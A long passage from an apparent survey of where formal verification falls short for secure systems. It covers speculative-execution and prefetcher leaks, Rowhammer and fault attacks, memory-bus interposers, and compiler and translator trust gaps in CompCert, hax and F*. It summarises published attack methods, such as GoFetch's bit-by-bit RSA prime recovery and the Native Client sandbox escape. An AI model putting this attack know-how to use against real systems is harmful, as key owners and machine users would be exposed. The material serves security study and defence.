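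Cauligi and Disselkoen's tool, Pitchfork, found violations in real cryptographic libraries. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) describes how to rewrite a program so that its speculative behaviour becomes part of its ordinary behaviour. An existing checker for the older constant-time property can then analyse the rewritten program.

Writing code that is secure under speculation is harder than checking it. A programmer can insert a barrier after every branch to make the processor wait, but this loses the speed gained from speculation. A faster method keeps a mask that records whether the processor has mispredicted a branch. After each branch, the program recomputes the condition with an instruction that the processor doesn't predict, and sets the mask from the result. It can then use the mask to replace a risky value with a harmless constant only while the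 processor is on a mispredicted path.

Jasmin, a language for writing fast and verifiable cryptography, has a type system that identifies where this masking is necessary. In *Typing High-Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1* (2023), Shivakumar, Barthe and colleagues give each variable two security levels, one for normal execution and one for execution after a wrong guess. A value loaded from a public array is public in normal execution, but after a wrong guess it might be a secret from beyond the end of the array. The type checker rejects any program that uses the value as an address or branches on it without masking it first. The protection slowed Kyber, a post-quantum encryption scheme, by less than 1% and had almost no effect on the elliptic-curve scheme X25519.

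Overhead this low is possible because cryptographic code has few branches and mostly reads from addresses known in advance. It should not be expected for a kernel or a web browser. The result covers only mispredicted branches of the bounds-check kind, as the paper's title indicates.

### Leaks outside the larger model

A model that includes the processor's wrong guesses still assumes that secret data is safe as long as no instruction, executed normally or speculatively, uses it in a way that could reveal it. Several later attacks worked without any such instruction.

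Hertzbleed, published in 2022, exploits the way processors manage power. A chip close to its power limit lowers its clock frequency, and the power it uses depends partly on the data it processes. Two runs of a constant-time program can therefore take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time. The researchers sent crafted messages to a server using SIKE, then a candidate for post-quantum encryption. For some values of the key's bits, these messages filled the calculation with zeros, which use less power, so the server replied sooner. The researchers recovered full keys over a network in 36 hours from Cloudflare's library and in 89 hours from Microsoft's. Mathematicians broke SIKE itself later that summer, so the attack now matters mainly for its method.

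GoFetch attacks a different optimisation, the prefetcher, which loads data into the cache before a program asks for it. Conventional prefetchers rely only on the addresses a program has already used, and constant-time code keeps secrets out of those. Apple's M-series chips also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher, which also uses the data itself. If a value in memory looks like an address, this prefetcher may load whatever is at that address. Earlier researchers had thought it did so only when a program was stepping through an array of addresses. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *GoFetch* (2024) that a single ordinary read could trigger it.

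An attacker can use this to test guesses about a secret. Suppose a program stores s ⊕ x, where s is secret and the attacker chooses x. The attacker picks an x that makes the result look like a valid address only if some guess about s is correct, then uses prime-and-probe to check whether the prefetcher loaded data from that address.

The attack on RSA, a public-key encryption scheme, in Go's standard library works on this principle. The secret key includes a prime p, and decrypting a message c begins with computing c mod p. The attacker hides several addresses in the lower part of c. If c is smaller than p, the result is c itself, so the addresses stay intact and the prefetcher reacts. If c is larger, reducing it mod p scrambles the addresses and the prefetcher does not react. The attacker learns from each message whether c < p, and can use this to recover p one bit at a time, starting with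 the most significant. Once 560 of its roughly 1,024 bits are known, an existing mathematical method recovers the rest.

Chen and colleagues used an unprivileged program, running on the same Apple M1 machine as the victim, to extract complete secret keys from four implementations.

| Target | Time alongside the victim | Later computation |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, Go | 49 minutes | negligible |
| Diffie-Hellman 2048, OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | negligible |
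| Kyber-512, reference code | 59 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Dilithium-2, Cloudflare's CIRCL | about 10 hours | about 5 hours |

The figure for Dilithium, a signature scheme, excludes a preparatory stage in which the attacker requests 4 billion signatures from the victim, which is hard to imagine on a real server. The attacks on RSA and Diffie-Hellman seem much more practical. OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same machine fall outside their threat model, and Go's developers considered the severity low. Neither team disputed in its reply that the code leaked its keys despite following the constant-time rules.

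Apple's newer chips also make predictions about memory reads. In January 2025, researchers including Jason Kim and Daniel Genkin published SLAP and FLOP, two attacks on these predictors. SLAP affects the M2 and later chips, which predict the address a program will read next. The researchers used it from a malicious web page in Safari to recover email contents and details of the user's browsing. FLOP affects the M3 and later chips, which predict the value a read will return. It worked against both Safari and Chrome, and revealed location history, calendar entries and credit card details. Both attacks targeted browsers rather than verified libraries, but a proof that assumes the processor mispredicts only branches would not cover a chip that computes with predicted values.

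Other attacks from 2025 broke defences that manufacturers had built in response to Spectre. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, researchers at ETH Zurich found that Intel processors update their branch predictors slightly late. If the processor enters the kernel before an update finishes, it can label a user program's prediction as the kernel's. On a fully patched Linux machine, this let an ordinary program read memory at about 5.6 kilobytes per second. The same group's *VMScape* let a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 4 processors read the memory of the program that hosts it, at about 32 bytes per second. Kernel developers can't find flaws like these by examining their code, because the code used the hardware's protections as instructed.

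### Contracts between hardware and software

After Spectre, several researchers argued that the ISA was inadequate. In the 2018 microkerneldude blog article *Insecure by design*, Gernot Heiser and Yuval Yarom point out that the ISA deliberately hides how long operations take, so nobody can tell from it whether a system leaks information. Kocher and colleagues wanted ISAs to state what a processor may and may not reveal.

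*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) developed this idea into a formal framework. A hardware-software contract lists, for each kind of instruction, what the chip is allowed to leak. Let contract(s) be everything on the list when the machine runs from starting state s, and observed(s) what an attacker actually sees. A chip satisfies the contract if, for any s and s′ that begin with identical caches and predictors,

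contract(s) = contract(s′) implies observed(s) = observed(s′)

The attacker learns nothing beyond what the leakage model lists. Combined with a proof that a program never puts secrets on that list, this result proves that the program does not leak its secrets when it runs on that chip. The leakage model is then a commitment the manufacturer can be held to, rather than an assumption about the hardware.

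On Reineke's processor with the fast division, dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 take different times, so a contract under which only the number being divided leaks is false. A contract under which the divisor leaks is true, but under it programmers can never divide by a secret. Under a more exact contract, only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 would leak. Programmers could then divide by a secret known to be larger than 1, but the designers could not add another shortcut later.

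Proving that a chip satisfies its contract is difficult because the proof must track every instruction in progress at once. The LeaVe tool has done this for three small open-source processors. Contract Shadow Logic has handled a simple processor that executes instructions out of order, but *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) acknowledges that scaling to more complex designs remains a problem.

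Lau and colleagues went further in 2026 with a processor that has a four-stage pipeline, branch prediction and interrupts. Their proof, checked in the Rocq proof assistant, uses an imaginary copy of the processor that contains dummy data instead of secrets. When the contract allows an outcome to leak, such as whether a branch is taken, the copy receives that outcome from the real processor. They proved that the copy always has the same timing as the original. Since the copy receives no other secret information, the original's timing cannot depend on any other secret information.

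The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. Lau and colleagues began with the usual constant-time list of what may leak, plus whether either operand of a multiplication is zero. They could not complete the proof until they added writes to the registers that control interrupts. One of these registers holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret written there would affect which instructions run next. Earlier work that verified constant-time software for RISC-V had missed this, because a proof at the ISA level does not require considering whether these writes leak.

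They then combined the result with an automatic check of a compiled program for Salsa20, an encryption algorithm. The combined theorem covers the program and the processor down to individual clock cycles, so no one has to trust the contract between them. It still assumes that the memory system's timing depends on addresses and not on the data stored there, an assumption that Apple's prefetcher violates. It doesn't cover power consumption, so it doesn't rule out an attack like Hertzbleed. The processor implements only part of the RISC-V instruction set and has not been made into a chip.

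Because the designs of commercial processors are secret, outsiders have to test the chips. The testing tool Revizor generates random programs and pairs of inputs that should look identical to an attacker under a given contract. It runs them on a real chip and reports any pair that an attacker could tell apart. This approach has rediscovered Spectre and found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. It works well for finding contract violations, but it cannot prove that a processor satisfies a contract.

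Manufacturers now make some narrower promises. Arm's data-independent timing mode (DIT) and Intel's equivalent (DOIT) guarantee that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they operate on, when software turns the mode on. The RISC-V extensions Zkt and Zvkt make a similar guarantee that always applies. According to Reineke, however, these guarantees don't exclude timing differences caused by speculation, and how to express them precisely as contracts was still an open research question as of October 2026.

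Even a partial guarantee about timing can help. GoFetch found that switching on DIT disables the prefetcher on Apple's M3, and that DOIT can do the same on the Intel chips that have one. DIT does not disable it on the M1 and M2. An independent developer later found an undocumented setting that does, but using it required kernel support that macOS did not provide at the time.

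## Hardware faults and physical access

Timing and speculation attacks reveal data but leave a program's results correct. A fault attack makes the hardware compute or store a wrong value, so it can break a system's correctness and integrity as well as its secrecy. Proofs about programs usually treat memory m as a table of values that obeys one rule:

read(write(m, a, v), b) = v if a = b, and read(m, b) otherwise

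Proofs of invariants assume at almost every step that a write to an address changes only the value at that address, and that memory changes only through writes. Murray and van Oorschot call this assumption implicit because it is built into the definition of memory. It lets the prover check only the values an instruction writes and treat all others as unchanged.

### One flipped bit in a type-safe program

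A Java virtual machine runs untrusted programs in the same address space as its own trusted code and keeps them apart by type checking. Before a program runs, a verifier confirms that it never treats a value of one type as another, for example by using a number as a memory address. Researchers had proved this type system sound, partly with machine-checked proofs. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) showed that a program that passed the verifier could still take over the virtual machine after a single memory error.

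The attack program creates one object of a class A, at address x, and fills the rest of its memory with objects of a class B. Nearly every field of every object contains x. The program then keeps rereading these fields until one changes.

If bit i of a field has flipped, the field contains x ⊕ 2ⁱ. The program still treats this as the address of an A object, and reads from it a field that is declared to point to a B object. The processor fetches whatever is stored at

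(x ⊕ 2ⁱ) + offset

where offset is the field's position within the object. This location is very likely to be a field of the same object or another one, and almost all of those contain x. The program now has x in two variables, one declared as a pointer to an A and the other as a pointer to a B.

Class A has an integer at the position where class B has a pointer. The program can therefore write any number through the variable of type A and read it back as a pointer through the variable of type B, which gives it access to any address. It can then change the virtual machine's security settings or run its own machine code.

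The layout lets the program exploit most bit flips in its memory. With objects of about 1,024 bytes on a 32-bit machine, the attack could exploit 26 of the 32 bits in each pointer. A flip in the lowest two bits produces a misaligned address, and a flip in the highest four produces an address outside the program's memory. On IBM's virtual machine, the program could exploit about 70% of all single-bit flips in its address space. When flips could occur anywhere in the computer's physical memory, the attack succeeded less often because the program occupied only part of that memory. It worked in 998 of 3,032 trials on IBM's virtual machine and 112 of 292 on Sun's.

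Govindavajhala and Appel calculated how often the attack would succeed before an error crashed the machine. If each error gives the attacker control with probability p and causes a crash with probability q, the chance of success is p/(p + q). They measured p = 0.33 and q = 0.13 on IBM's virtual machine, which gives about 71%. To test this with real errors, they heated the memory chips to between 80 and 100°C with a 50-watt spotlight bulb. The success rate over about 15 trials was roughly as predicted.

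An attacker who couldn't heat the chips had to wait for a natural error, which Govindavajhala and Appel thought would take several months on a desktop computer.

### Rowhammer and the Native Client escape

Rowhammer lets software itself cause memory errors. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Accessing a row discharges and recharges it, which slightly disturbs the rows next to it. The memory refreshes the charge in every row at regular intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds in 2015. If a program accesses a row enough times between refreshes, it can flip bits in a neighboring row, even one it has no permission to write.

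Seaborn and Dullien (2015) found that some of the laptops they tested were vulnerable, and built two attacks. One escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that let Google's Chrome browser run downloaded machine code. A validator first checked that the code contained only permitted instructions. This check is difficult on x86 processors because instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of a harmless instruction can make the processor execute a forbidden one hidden in its bytes. Native Client therefore required programs to round the target of every computed jump down to a multiple of 32, and the validator checked that no instruction crossed a 32-byte boundary.

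The attack filled 250 megabytes with valid jump sequences and hammered them. Some bit flips changed which register a jump used. The program still rounded the address in the original register, but the processor jumped to an unrounded address in another. Because sandboxed programs could read their own code, the attacker could inspect each flip before deciding whether to use it. The attack could exploit 13% of the possible flips, and Seaborn and Dullien expected more work to raise this figure.

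Native Client's developers responded by banning the instruction that the attack used to flush data from the cache so that each access reached the memory chips. This made bit flips harder to cause, but the sandbox still depended on its code staying unchanged after validation.

The other attack ran as an ordinary Linux program and flipped a bit in a page table. This gave the program write access to one of its own page tables, and so to all of physical memory. seL4 also keeps its page tables in ordinary memory, so its integrity proof offers no protection against a program that can flip bits in them.

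### The verified checker that Chrome did not use

Nobody had formally verified the validator that approved the code in the 2015 attack, although a verified checker for Native Client already existed. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built *RockSalt* (2012) after a public contest exposed exploitable bugs in early versions of Google's checker. RockSalt's core is about 80 lines in the Coq proof assistant, compared with about 600 statements of C in Google's checker, and it ran faster on a large test program.

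The escape was not an attack on verified software, because RockSalt was not the deployed checker. Harvard Magazine's *A software called RockSalt developed by Harvard researchers boosts app security* reported only that the team expected future browsers to include it. RockSalt also covered only 32-bit x86 code, excluding floating-point instructions, while the attack targeted the 64-bit version of Native Client.

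However, RockSalt's proof would not have prevented this kind of attack. It shows that if a program passes the check, then at every step the registers that define its memory segments keep their values and the code segment contains exactly the bytes that the checker examined. In the model, the code stays the same because permitted instructions write only to the data segments, which don't overlap it. On a real machine, Rowhammer can flip bits in the code without writing to it.

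The proof rules out the kind of mistake the contest exposed, where a checker accepts code it should reject, but it can't guarantee that the code stays the same after a correct check. Govindavajhala and Appel had described the same weakness in Java. The hypervisor failed in a similar way when it checked a harmless page table in the cache while memory held a dangerous one.

### Faults that reveal signing keys

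A fault can also expose a secret without giving the attacker control of the machine. Deterministic digital signature schemes such as Ed25519 produce the same signature each time the same key signs the same message. Each signature combines the key with a one-time secret number, which the signer computes from the key and the message. An outsider has one equation with two unknowns, the key and the secret number, and so cannot solve for either.

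A fault can expose the signing key if it disturbs one of two signings of the same message after the signer has computed the one-time number. The two signatures then give two different equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone who has both signatures can solve for the key.

To save time, many RSA implementations calculate a signature separately for each of the two secret primes and then combine the results. In 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that an error in one of these calculations can produce a signature that reveals the primes.

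A proof of functional correctness does not cover a run in which the hardware changes a value partway through. Correct Ed25519 code must be deterministic, because the specification defines how to compute the one-time number. The designers chose this to protect against faulty random number generators, which had exposed keys by producing the same number twice. Mixing in fresh randomness makes a fault attack harder, but the code then no longer matches the original specification.

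In *Microarchitectural Vulnerabilities in Heterogeneous Computing and Cloud Systems*, Weissman (2024) describes a Rowhammer attack on RSA signing in the wolfSSL library, launched from an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) with access to the main processor's memory. Weissman also found that Rowhammer can flip two adjacent bits on modern hardware, and that such faults in the one-time number used by ECDSA, another widely used signature scheme, could make its keys much easier to recover.

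### Rowhammer on newer memory

Memory manufacturers responded to Rowhammer with target row refresh, which tracks heavily accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It has only a few counters, so attackers learned to overwhelm it by also accessing decoy rows. DDR5, the current generation of main memory, has an improved version and built-in error correction.

In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how the improved version operates and found that it leaves far fewer gaps, spread over many refresh intervals, but they still got past it. According to Red Hot Cyber, a trade site, they flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and gained full control of a typical machine with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. An attack on a virtual machine's RSA keys worked on 73% of the modules. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer, according to SecurityWeek's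 *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, so the results don't show how well other manufacturers' DDR5 resists the attack.

Graphics processors have their own memory, and attacks on it have improved quickly. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight, and a single flip could reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80%. NVIDIA advised owners to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

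A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was not enough. Earlier attacks accessed decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target, which cause the flips. GPUThor accesses the decoys less often and spends more of its time on the rows next to the target. With ECC off, it caused about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack.

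With ECC on, the researchers gained full control of a machine with an A6000 in two ways. First, three flips in one word can be misread as a single flip elsewhere, so the ECC changes the wrong bit and passes on bad data. Second, the card detects double flips but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted value in that time. Even if the attack gains nothing else, a double flip makes the card unusable until someone resets it. On the A6000, this happened about once an hour.

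The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. In a bulletin, the research-computing consortium OSG (2026) notes that GPUThor has no CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability, and describes Rowhammer as a class of attacks not specific to NVIDIA.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Someone with physical access can interfere with memory more directly. This matters most for confidential computing, which aims to protect a program even from the machine's owner, such as a cloud provider. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation, a statement of which code is running on genuine hardware. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket.

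| Attack | Memory | Systems attacked | Equipment cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Redirects memory accesses |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |

Battering RAM uses a board that breaks the assumption that a read returns the last value written to that address. The board behaves normally during startup, when the processor checks for this kind of interference, and later redirects accesses from protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. This let the researchers read and change protected data on SGX, and replay old data on SEV-SNP to make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation.

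WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory bus. Both rely on deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address. An attacker can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets from them. Both attacks recovered attestation signing keys, which an attacker can use to sign attestations for a machine that has no protection. TEE.fail also extracted an ECDSA key from OpenSSL in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, even though the signing code was constant-time. The usual leakage model for constant-time code omits the ciphertexts of the values a program stores.

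Intel and AMD replied that these protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD planned no mitigations, and Intel did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap. This matches the limits they had published, but it leaves customers having to trust the machine's operator, who is best placed to install an interposer.

The first version of SGX protected memory more strongly than the later server version. It used encryption that changed with every write and integrity checks that detected altered or replayed data. However, it could protect at most a few hundred megabytes, and Intel dropped these features from the server version to support much larger memories.

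### Defences with a bounded fault model

A proof can include faults if it says which ones may happen. Let F be the set of faults the model allows, and run(x, f) the output for input x when fault f occurs. A program tolerates F if

for all x and all f in F: run(x, f) = run(x, no fault) or run(x, f) = error

For any fault in the set F that the proof considers, the program may stop with an error, but it never releases a wrong result. The guarantee doesn't extend to faults outside F, and no proof can cover every fault, because a large enough one could replace the whole program.

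Error correction (ECC) also has a limit, usually two bit flips per word. Govindavajhala and Appel recommended ECC in 2003 and argued that three flips would almost never occur in one word without smaller errors appearing first. Their argument assumed that errors are rare and random, and Rowhammer's are not. In a sample of memory from four graphics cards with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

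Govindavajhala and Appel also suggested logging corrected errors and disabling untrusted programs when the number rises sharply. Such logging could still expose many attacks, but on NVIDIA's cards the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The card's record of retired memory rows reflects only errors that the ECC detected.

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is a more thorough defence against Rowhammer, in which the memory counts accesses to every row and alerts the system when there are too many. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as a fully approved standard that current DDR5 systems don't yet support. PRAC deals only with flips caused by repeated access, so it would not stop an attacker who uses a heat lamp or an interposer. According to Google, memory encryption offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer unless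 it includes cryptographic integrity checks.

Software can guard against hardware faults by doing each calculation twice and comparing the results. Perry, Mackey and colleagues proved in *Fault-Tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007) that a type checker can enforce this. Under their model, any program that passes the checker tolerates a single fault in the processor's registers. The protected programs took about 34% longer to run. The model allows only one fault per run and assumes that ECC protects main memory, so it excludes the bit flips that GPUThor produces.

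A common precaution is to verify each signature before releasing it. This catches many faults, but it can fail if the message has changed in memory, because the check may read the same corrupted copy. In *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2013), Rauzy and Guilley analysed RSA signing with no protection and with two published countermeasures. They found many successful attacks on the unprotected version and on the countermeasure proposed by Adi Shamir. The one by Aumüller and colleagues resisted every attack that used one fault in their model, but it resisted two faults only if they assumed a weaker attacker.

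## Compilers, code translators and proof checkers

Programmers usually write fault countermeasures in source code, but an optimising compiler may remove the protection by deleting a second calculation that looks redundant. Similarly, a property proved about source code holds for the running program only if every tool in between preserves it.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes how two cryptographic libraries use these tools. Researchers wrote most of HACL\* in a subset of F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof system. A tool called KaRaMeL translates the F\* into C, and an ordinary C compiler turns the C into machine code. For newer algorithms in libcrux, a library from Bhargavan's company Cryspen, programmers write Rust. A tool called hax translates the Rust into F\* for the proof, while the Rust compiler separately turns the same source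 into machine code.

| Step | Example | What users trust if nobody has verified the step |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to proof language | hax | The translation has the same meaning as the source |
| Checking the proof | F\*, Isabelle/HOL, Lean | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Proof language to C | KaRaMeL | The C does what the verified program does |
| C or Rust to assembly | GCC, Clang, the Rust compiler | The compiled code gives the same results and leaks nothing more |
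| Assembly to executable | Assembler and linker | Instructions and addresses come out as intended |

### Csmith and CompCert

Compilers mistranslate programs fairly often. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each program has one correct result. Each program prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. They compiled every program with several compilers and optimisation settings. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had mistranslated the program.

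"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, most of them in GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang. Every compiler tested, including commercial ones, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of these compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had written and verified in the Coq proof assistant. Its main theorem resembles seL4's refinement result. For a source program S without undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array,

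if compile(S) = T, then behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)

where behaviours(…) is the set of possible runs, each described by its inputs and outputs and by whether it ends.

The bugs that Csmith found in CompCert lay outside this theorem. Some were in the front end, which prepares a C program for the verified stages and was itself unverified at the time. In two others, CompCert tried to reserve more stack space than a PowerPC instruction's 16-bit field can specify, because its formal model of the processor did not include that limit. The assembler rejected these values, as the developers had expected.

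CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the development version of early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. They had found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested, but CompCert's seemed to have none. This is strong evidence that the proof removed real bugs, although Csmith's test programs left out some features of C, including floating-point numbers and dynamic memory allocation.

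In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), Monniaux and Boulmé found that users still have to trust Coq, the OCaml compiler, and the tool that turns CompCert's Coq code into OCaml. Users also have to trust the formal descriptions of C and of each processor, and the last compilation steps, which expand some compound instructions and print the assembly text.

CompCert's calls to ordinary OCaml code create a less obvious risk. Unverified OCaml code makes some decisions, such as which register should hold each variable, and a verified checker tests them, because they are easier to check than to make. Reasoning about this code in Coq requires an axiom that a function of a certain type exists. A Coq function always returns the same output for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep hidden state and return something different the second time. A proof that depended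 on the two outputs being equal would be wrong about the running compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé trace later CompCert bugs to wrong axioms and to specifications that left out too much, as the PowerPC model had.

### How a correct compiler can break constant-time code

CompCert's theorem does not cover branches, memory addresses or time, so a compiler could satisfy it and still add a branch that depends on a secret.

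In 2024, Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield demonstrated an attack of this kind, called Clangover, on the reference code for ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. One routine turns each bit of a secret message into a number, which is 0 if the bit is 0 and 1,665 if it is 1. The programmers had avoided a branch by turning the bit into a mask m and computing

m ∧ 1665

With certain optimisation settings, some versions of Clang replaced this calculation with a test of the bit and a jump. The results were identical, so by the usual standard Clang had compiled the code correctly.

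An attacker can exploit the jump because ML-KEM decryption encrypts the recovered message again to check that the sender built the ciphertext correctly. The routine therefore runs on message bits that depend on the secret key. Purnal recovered a complete ML-KEM-512 key in less than ten minutes by sending chosen ciphertexts and timing whole decryptions. To fix this, the maintainers moved the selection into a separate source file, where the compiler cannot combine it with the surrounding code unless someone turns on optimisation across files.

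A stronger theorem can rule out such changes. If leak(S, p, k) is what program S leaks on public input p and secret k, the compiler must also satisfy

if leak(S, p, k₀) = leak(S, p, k₁) for all p, k₀ and k₁, then leak(T, p, k₀) = leak(T, p, k₁) for all p, k₀ and k₁

In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved that a slightly modified CompCert preserves the constant-time property. For many of its stages, they showed that the leakage of the output program is a function of the leakage of the input program, so two source runs that leak the same things produce two compiled runs that leak the same things. Where no such function was available, they had to compare four runs at once, two of the source program and two of the compiled one. They reused much of the original correctness proof.

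A realistic compiler can be proved to preserve constant-time code, but most cryptographic code still goes through GCC, Clang or the Rust compiler, which optimise more aggressively and have no such proof. Bhargavan says Cryspen relies on careful coding to discourage compilers from adding branches and gives no formal guarantee about side channels in the executable. The company plans to work with researchers who analyse compiled programs directly.

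### Checking seL4's compiled binary

Instead of verifying a compiler, one can check what it produced. Sewell, Myreen and Klein did this for seL4 in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), using an unmodified copy of GCC. Their tool works on one function at a time:

1. It translates the machine code into logic, using a detailed formal model of the ARM instruction set.
2. It translates the C function, as the existing seL4 proof describes it, into the same form.
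3. It asks automatic solvers to prove that the machine code does only what the C function allows.

Loops need more work because the tool must find a relation between the two versions that every iteration preserves. At GCC's first optimisation level, the check included all the C functions that the earlier proof covered. At the second, it included most of the kernel. Like the earlier proof, it left out the handwritten assembly.

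C is difficult to describe formally, and the seL4 team could have misread the standard. Such a mistake would not matter with the binary check, which is an advantage over a verified compiler. The C description becomes an intermediate step, and the argument holds if the proofs connecting it to the specification and to the machine code both hold. Users must instead trust the ARM model, the solvers and the checking tool.

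However, the tool compares results and does not check for leaks, so it would miss a branch like the one Clang added to ML-KEM. It also has to run again whenever the kernel, the compiler or the compiler's settings change.

### The translation from Rust to F\*

When programmers write Rust and prove properties of its F\* translation, an error in the translator can make the proof apply to a different program from the one that runs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, analysed hax, one such translator, for these errors. Google is helping to develop some of the implementations that use hax, and Signal's post-quantum protocol has served as a test for them.

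The translator takes the Rust compiler's internal representation of a program and applies 35 phases in sequence. Each removes a feature that F\* handles differently, such as loops or mutable variables. Nobody has proved that the phases preserve a program's meaning. The accompanying F\* library also declares 113 operations without defining them. *The Verification Facade*, from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, puts this at about 19% of the library's model of integers.

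Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate the gaps. All compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without warnings. With full checking, F\* accepted three of the translations and rejected two.

The clearest case is an implementation of Ed25519 signatures with a deliberate mistake. The code must clear the highest bit of a secret number before using it, but this version sets the bit. The next line uses a hax command that makes F\* assume the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts the code, and anything follows from a contradiction, so F\* accepts every later claim in the function. The program still produces valid signatures, so ordinary tests pass.

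The second accepted program involves integer overflow. Rust stops a debug build when a calculation exceeds the range of its integer type, but by default a release build, which is what developers normally deploy, silently wraps the result around. hax models the debug behaviour, so if unverified code calls a verified function with a number that is too large, the program crashes in the model but continues with a wrong value when deployed. A verified caller would first have to prove that its number was small enough.

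The third is a correct implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, which rotates the bits of a word by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Rotation was one of the undefined operations, so F\* had no information about what it computes. Symbolic Software argues that F\* would also accept rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6. That is true if the proof only has to show that the program doesn't crash. But nobody could prove that the wrong cipher matches a full specification of ChaCha20, because F\* could not show that a rotation by 15 equals one by 16. Standard test vectors would also catch the mistake.

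The two rejected programs contain loops that retry until a random value passes a test. In ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, the retries keep signatures from revealing the key. To prove that a loop ends, F\* needs a number that gets smaller each round. If the programmer does not supply one, hax uses 0, so F\* must prove that 0 < 0. Kobeissi concludes that F\* can prove nothing useful about such a loop.

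This default is less dangerous than the false assumption in the Ed25519 program, because an impossible condition stops a proof instead of letting one through. A tutorial from Cryspen explains that the value 0 "always fails" and that the programmer then has to supply a better one. Symbolic Software attributes the two rejections to an unrelated limitation of F\*, but the condition 0 < 0 should have caused a rejection anyway. The default becomes dangerous when a project tells F\* to accept a whole module without full checking, which Symbolic Software says is common for modules with these loops.

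### The developers' position

Bhargavan set out Cryspen's position in February 2026, two months before Kobeissi's paper. He wrote that users must trust hax, F\* and the Rust compiler, and that the guarantees extend only to verified modules. He added that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested to learn of one that a tool had introduced.

The company's later posts don't mention the paper, but they describe work on some of the same weaknesses. According to Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026), the F\* library gained a concrete definition of left rotation in May. Cryspen's *Core-models* names three trusted components, which are the translation, the models of Rust's standard library and a small set of handwritten primitives. The developers now write the library models in Rust, so they can compare each model with the real function on many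 inputs. A second set of tests checks that calls return the same values after translation, but only for the version of hax that produces Lean code. The developers say they still need to evaluate how well this prevents errors.

The new Lean version also uses a different translator, a separate tool called Aeneas, instead of the 35-phase engine, according to Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026). Translations to F\* still go through the old engine. Kobeissi's company had named Aeneas as an example of the approach needed to fix the deepest gaps.

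Cryspen and Kobeissi therefore agree that the translator belongs to the trusted computing base. They differ more on how much assurance remains. Kobeissi's programs show that F\* can accept insecure code, but the worst of them works only if a programmer writes a false assumption, which a reviewer can search for. The arithmetic gap seems more troubling because it can arise without any false assumption, in a release build with an unverified caller.

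Such tools can also be verified. Dafny is a programming language with its own compiler and automatic verifier, and users have found errors in both that undermine its guarantees. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) built a verified compiler for a subset of Dafny and a verified version of the component that determines what must be proved.

### Compiled code inside a Lean proof

Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the proof checker accepts false proofs. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce this risk by using large programs called tactics to search for a proof and a much smaller program, the kernel, to check it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing only the minimum machinery that Lean's logic needs. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject its proof, and people can write a second kernel to check the first. F\* lacks this protection because it accepts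 answers from Z3, a large automatic solver, without checking them in a small kernel.

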